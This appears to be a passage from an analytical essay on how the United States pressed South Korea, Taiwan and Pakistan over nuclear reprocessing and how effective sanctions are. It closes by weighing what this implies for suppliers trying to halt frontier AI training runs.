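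France was harder to win over. *Memorandum From Jan Lodal and David Elliott of the National Security Council* reports that France told Washington it wouldn't object if South Korea cancelled the contract, provided someone reimbursed the French company for the $4 million it had spent. But the French government didn't want to break the contract itself. *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers* (Choi and Lee, 2024) explains that President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing wanted American help with missiles and computers, while France's atomic energy commission wanted export sales.

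Giscard d'Estaing withheld approval for the plant as his talks with Washington progressed. In December, South Korean officials learned the reason for the delay. On 14 January 1976 the deputy prime minister told the American ambassador that his government was close to reversing its position but needed more time, according to *US Department of State Cable, ROK Nuclear Reprocessing* (1976). The ambassador pressed for immediate cancellation, and Seoul cancelled that month. Choi and Lee conclude that Seoul gave up once it was clear that France would not deliver.

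The weapons programme continued for most of another year. *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* (Hayes and Moon, 2011) reports that Park suspended it in December 1976, after American officials had warned that it threatened the alliance. The paper gives more weight to signs that the United States would still defend South Korea, such as its huge show of force after North Korean soldiers killed two Americans that August. It also cites a 1978 CIA report that mentions the weapons team's poor performance. Missile work resumed in 1977, but the CIA found no evidence in 1978 that South Korea was designing a nuclear weapon or trying to acquire bomb material.

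American pressure succeeded partly because the only company with a contract to supply the plant needed permission from the French government, which wanted something from Washington. The threat to withdraw loans might have failed if France had delivered the plant and then sold South Korea reactors too. Washington could also reassure Park, who wanted a bomb mainly because he feared losing American protection. Lodal and Elliott had predicted that stopping one purchase would not remove that fear.

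### Taiwan's repeated attempts

Taiwan had a Canadian research reactor of the same model as CIRUS. In 1972 the CIA estimated that the reactor could produce enough plutonium for two weapons a year. American officials learned in October 1973 that Taiwan was discussing a reprocessing plant with Belgian and French companies. They sent a team of experts, who warned that American nuclear cooperation was at risk. Taiwan's foreign minister assured the team that Taiwan had dropped the idea.

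Burr's documents show that in 1976 the United States obtained what it considered conclusive evidence that Taiwan's nuclear research institute was secretly trying to acquire reprocessing technology. Premier Chiang Ching-kuo promised to stop, but within months the institute was in contact with a Dutch firm about the same technology. Inspectors then found an exit from the reactor's fuel pond that international safeguards didn't cover, so someone might have been able to remove fuel unnoticed.

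In March 1977 the United States demanded that Taiwan suspend the reactor, hand over its plutonium and end all work on materials usable in weapons. By May Taiwan had stopped the reactor and closed the laboratory that most worried the Americans. The official explanation was routine maintenance, and only a few officials at the institute knew that this was a cover story. A further inspection in 1978 raised suspicions of a secret enrichment programme and led to another demand. Chiang complained that the United States was treating Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate".

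Taiwan put up with this because it depended on American weapons, reactor fuel and diplomatic support, and would have struggled to replace any of them. Even West Germany, whose companies wanted to join Taiwanese reactor projects in 1980, discussed the conditions with Washington first. The United States also had no competing reason to be lenient. Its larger aim was a good relationship with Beijing, which a Taiwanese bomb would have damaged. But pursuing that relationship also gave Taiwan a motive to build a bomb, because in 1979 Washington broke off formal relations with Taiwan and announced the end of their defence treaty.

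In the late 1980s Taiwan again tried to set up a secret facility for separating plutonium, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed*. This time the CIA had an informant, Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, who was deputy director of the research institute. Chang says the agency contacted him in 1982. He met its officers every two or three months, mostly to discuss what the government was buying for its weapons research (Taipei Times' *Defector reveals mini-nuke project against China*).

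The United States took Chang out of the country in January 1988. American officials then visited the institute and found a hot cell, a shielded room where technicians can handle highly radioactive material. Taiwan had not yet separated any plutonium there. Under American pressure, it agreed to dismantle the hot cell and shut down the reactor, and it handed over its heavy water.

The Diplomat's *Taiwan's 20th Century Brush With a Nuclear Capability* (2019) explains that Taiwan wanted the ability to build a device within a few months, presumably too fast for Washington or Beijing to intervene. The United States prevented this, but Taiwan's promises would not have been enough. It took sixteen years of attention, repeated inspections and an agent near the top of Taiwan's nuclear research institute.

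### Pakistan and the war in Afghanistan

Pakistan also ordered a reprocessing plant from France, which it wanted urgently after India's test. France resisted American pressure longer in this case. In March 1976 the French foreign minister answered a letter from Kissinger by saying he saw "no reasons not to sign" the agreements that week, according to the Office of the Historian's *France, 1973–1976*.

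France announced in December that it would allow no further reprocessing exports, but this didn't cancel Pakistan's existing contract. The Office of the Historian's *Telegram 10323 From the Department of State to the Embassy in France* shows that Washington asked Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, to postpone the project indefinitely. He didn't give it up, and France withdrew from the contract in 1978.

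By then Pakistan was also working on enrichment. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had taken centrifuge designs home from his job at a Dutch subcontractor of a European enrichment company. Pakistan bought many of the parts from European firms, often items that export rules didn't yet cover. Western governments noticed some of these purchases in 1978, and the United States cut off most aid to Pakistan in April 1979. The suppliers had blocked plutonium from the French plant, but Pakistan was making progress towards a uranium bomb.

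In December 1979 the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the United States needed Pakistan's help to arm the Afghan resistance. Pakistan's military ruler, Zia ul-Haq, dismissed an offer of $400 million in aid as "peanuts". In 1981 President Reagan offered $3.2 billion over six years, and Congress allowed him to waive the sanctions imposed over Pakistan's nuclear programme. A 1985 law required the president to certify each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device. Presidents did so until 1990, by which time Soviet troops had left Afghanistan and Pakistan could build a bomb. Pakistan tested several nuclear devices in 1998.

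Burr writes that Washington lacked the power to change the direction of India's and Pakistan's programmes. In Pakistan's case it also chose not to use much of the power it had. Cleary, in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making*, finds that leaders are most likely to give up reprocessing and enrichment if they consider the American relationship vital and believe that continuing would endanger it. Pakistan's leader, Zia, valued American money and weapons, but he had good reason to think he could get them and still build the bomb.

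### Miller's case for deterrence

The four cases suggest that outsiders struggle to stop a programme that a determined government has already started. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), the political scientist Nicholas Miller argues that such cases hide the main benefit of sanctions, which is to deter governments from starting.

Miller analysed which countries pursued nuclear weapons between 1950 and 2000, compiled a separate set of cases in which the United States imposed sanctions over nuclear programmes, and examined the South Korean and Taiwanese programmes in detail. He places the turning point in the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws requiring the US government to cut off aid or nuclear exports in many such cases. Before then, a government planning to build a bomb could reasonably doubt that the United States would punish it.

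Miller found that sanctions imposed since then have generally failed to halt programmes already under way. But countries that depended heavily on the United States for trade or security became less likely to start one. The remaining programmes mostly belonged to isolated governments with little to lose, such as North Korea's, so sanctions rarely stopped them.

The comparison over time is the best part of Miller's argument. South Korea and Taiwan depended on the United States in the early 1970s and started programmes anyway, so dependence alone did not deter them. But the new laws took effect at about the same time as nuclear suppliers adopted stricter rules and more states joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the effects are hard to separate. Taiwan's second attempt is also a problem for the argument, because Taiwan was still dependent and the laws were in force. One could reply that Taiwan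 wanted to be able to build a bomb quickly but had not decided to build one.

Pakistan's case shows that Congress can't make a threat fully automatic. US laws required a penalty for Pakistan over its nuclear programme, but Congress let the president waive it when he put another goal first.

### Why sanctions studies disagree

Researchers who study economic sanctions in general disagree over a similar question. The best-known count of successes is in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (1990), by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott. They gave each case two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the target did what the sanctioning country wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They counted a case as a success if the two scores multiplied to 9 or more. By this test, 40 of 115 cases between 1914 and 1990 succeeded, or about 35 per cent. A later edition with more cases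 gave 34 per cent.

Robert Pape re-examined the 40 successes in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997) and accepted only five of them.

| Pape's judgement | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| Sanctions succeeded | 5 |
| Force, or the threat of it, decided the outcome | 18 |
| The target didn't make the concession | 8 |
| The dispute didn't count as a case of economic sanctions | 6 |
| The evidence was too unclear to decide | 3 |

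Pape counted five successes in 115 cases, or about 4 per cent. Much of the gap between his figure and Hufbauer's comes from what each counts as a success. Hufbauer and his colleagues credit sanctions that contributed to a result, even alongside military pressure, whereas Pape asked whether sanctions could replace force. His stricter test is probably the fairer one for a cloud company, which has no military force to use.

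Both counts mainly cover sanctions that a government imposed. Daniel Drezner pointed out in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003) that a target which expects to give in has good reason to do so before sanctions begin. He tested this on cases of American economic pressure and found that most successes came at the threat stage. The governments that held out until sanctions began were, on the whole, those most willing to bear them.

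Statisticians call this a selection effect, meaning that the cases we can observe are not typical of all cases. Suppose 100 governments are considering a forbidden programme and know that the United States punishes such programmes. Seventy never start. Of the 30 that do, 15 stop when the United States threatens them. The other 15 carry on despite the threats, and three of them give in once it imposes sanctions.

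The same sanctions policy can appear to fail or succeed depending on which cases a researcher counts. Counting only imposed sanctions gives 3 successes in 15 cases, or 20 per cent. Adding cases where sanctions were only threatened gives 18 in 30, or 60 per cent. Adding governments that never started a programme gives 88 in 100.

The highest figure is the least reliable, because nobody can see why the 70 governments never started programmes. If 50 of them would have lost interest anyway, the policy influenced at most 38 of the remaining 50 governments, or 76 per cent. Supporters of almost any threat could claim successes that nobody can observe. Miller compares how often dependent and independent countries started programmes before and after the threat became credible, which is better than simply assuming such successes.

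For AI, this means that if a few developers defied their suppliers, that would not prove threats are useless, since others might have quietly changed their plans. But no supplier is known to have threatened a developer over a training run, so we can't infer from the lack of open confrontations whether such threats would work.

### Where the comparison with AI companies fails

The United States asked Park to give up reprocessing while offering to keep supporting South Korea's civilian nuclear power programme. Lodal and Elliott noted that the country's power stations would not need reprocessing for several years, and perhaps never. A frontier training run can't be divided in this way, because the same run produces both the commercial product and whatever is dangerous about it. A developer that stops the run also gives up the product it hoped to sell.

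Compensating an AI supplier for lost income would also cost much more than compensating a nuclear supplier. France asked for $4 million to cover its company's expenses on the South Korean plant. Anthropic's full monthly rent to SpaceX is more than a hundred times that, even after adjusting for inflation. The proposed international halt would require compensating or overruling many companies with such contracts.

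AI training also moves faster than a nuclear programme. South Korea signed the French contract in April 1975 and cancelled it nine months later, before construction of the plant had begun. A 100-day training run started on the day of signing would have finished in July, before South Korea had refused the American request.

The targets in all four cases were governments, and in South Korea and Taiwan one man could order the programme to stop. Most frontier developers are private companies, which are weaker in some ways, since a company has no army and its home state can prosecute it. But a company can challenge an order in court, and its investors and employees may resist a halt that a dictator could have imposed.

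The patron's position is also different for AI. The United States was far stronger than South Korea or Taiwan and had its own reasons to oppose their nuclear weapons programmes. Canada's conditions worked partly because the United States was pressing for the same thing. If a country objected to an American training run, the US government might back the developer. The closest nuclear equivalent would be Canada trying to stop the American weapons programme by withholding uranium.

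Bomb material is scarce, and a country has to produce more of it for each weapon. When Taiwan closed its reactor and gave up its heavy water, it lost things it could not quickly replace. An AI developer, by contrast, could hand over a finished model's weights and keep a copy that worked just as well.
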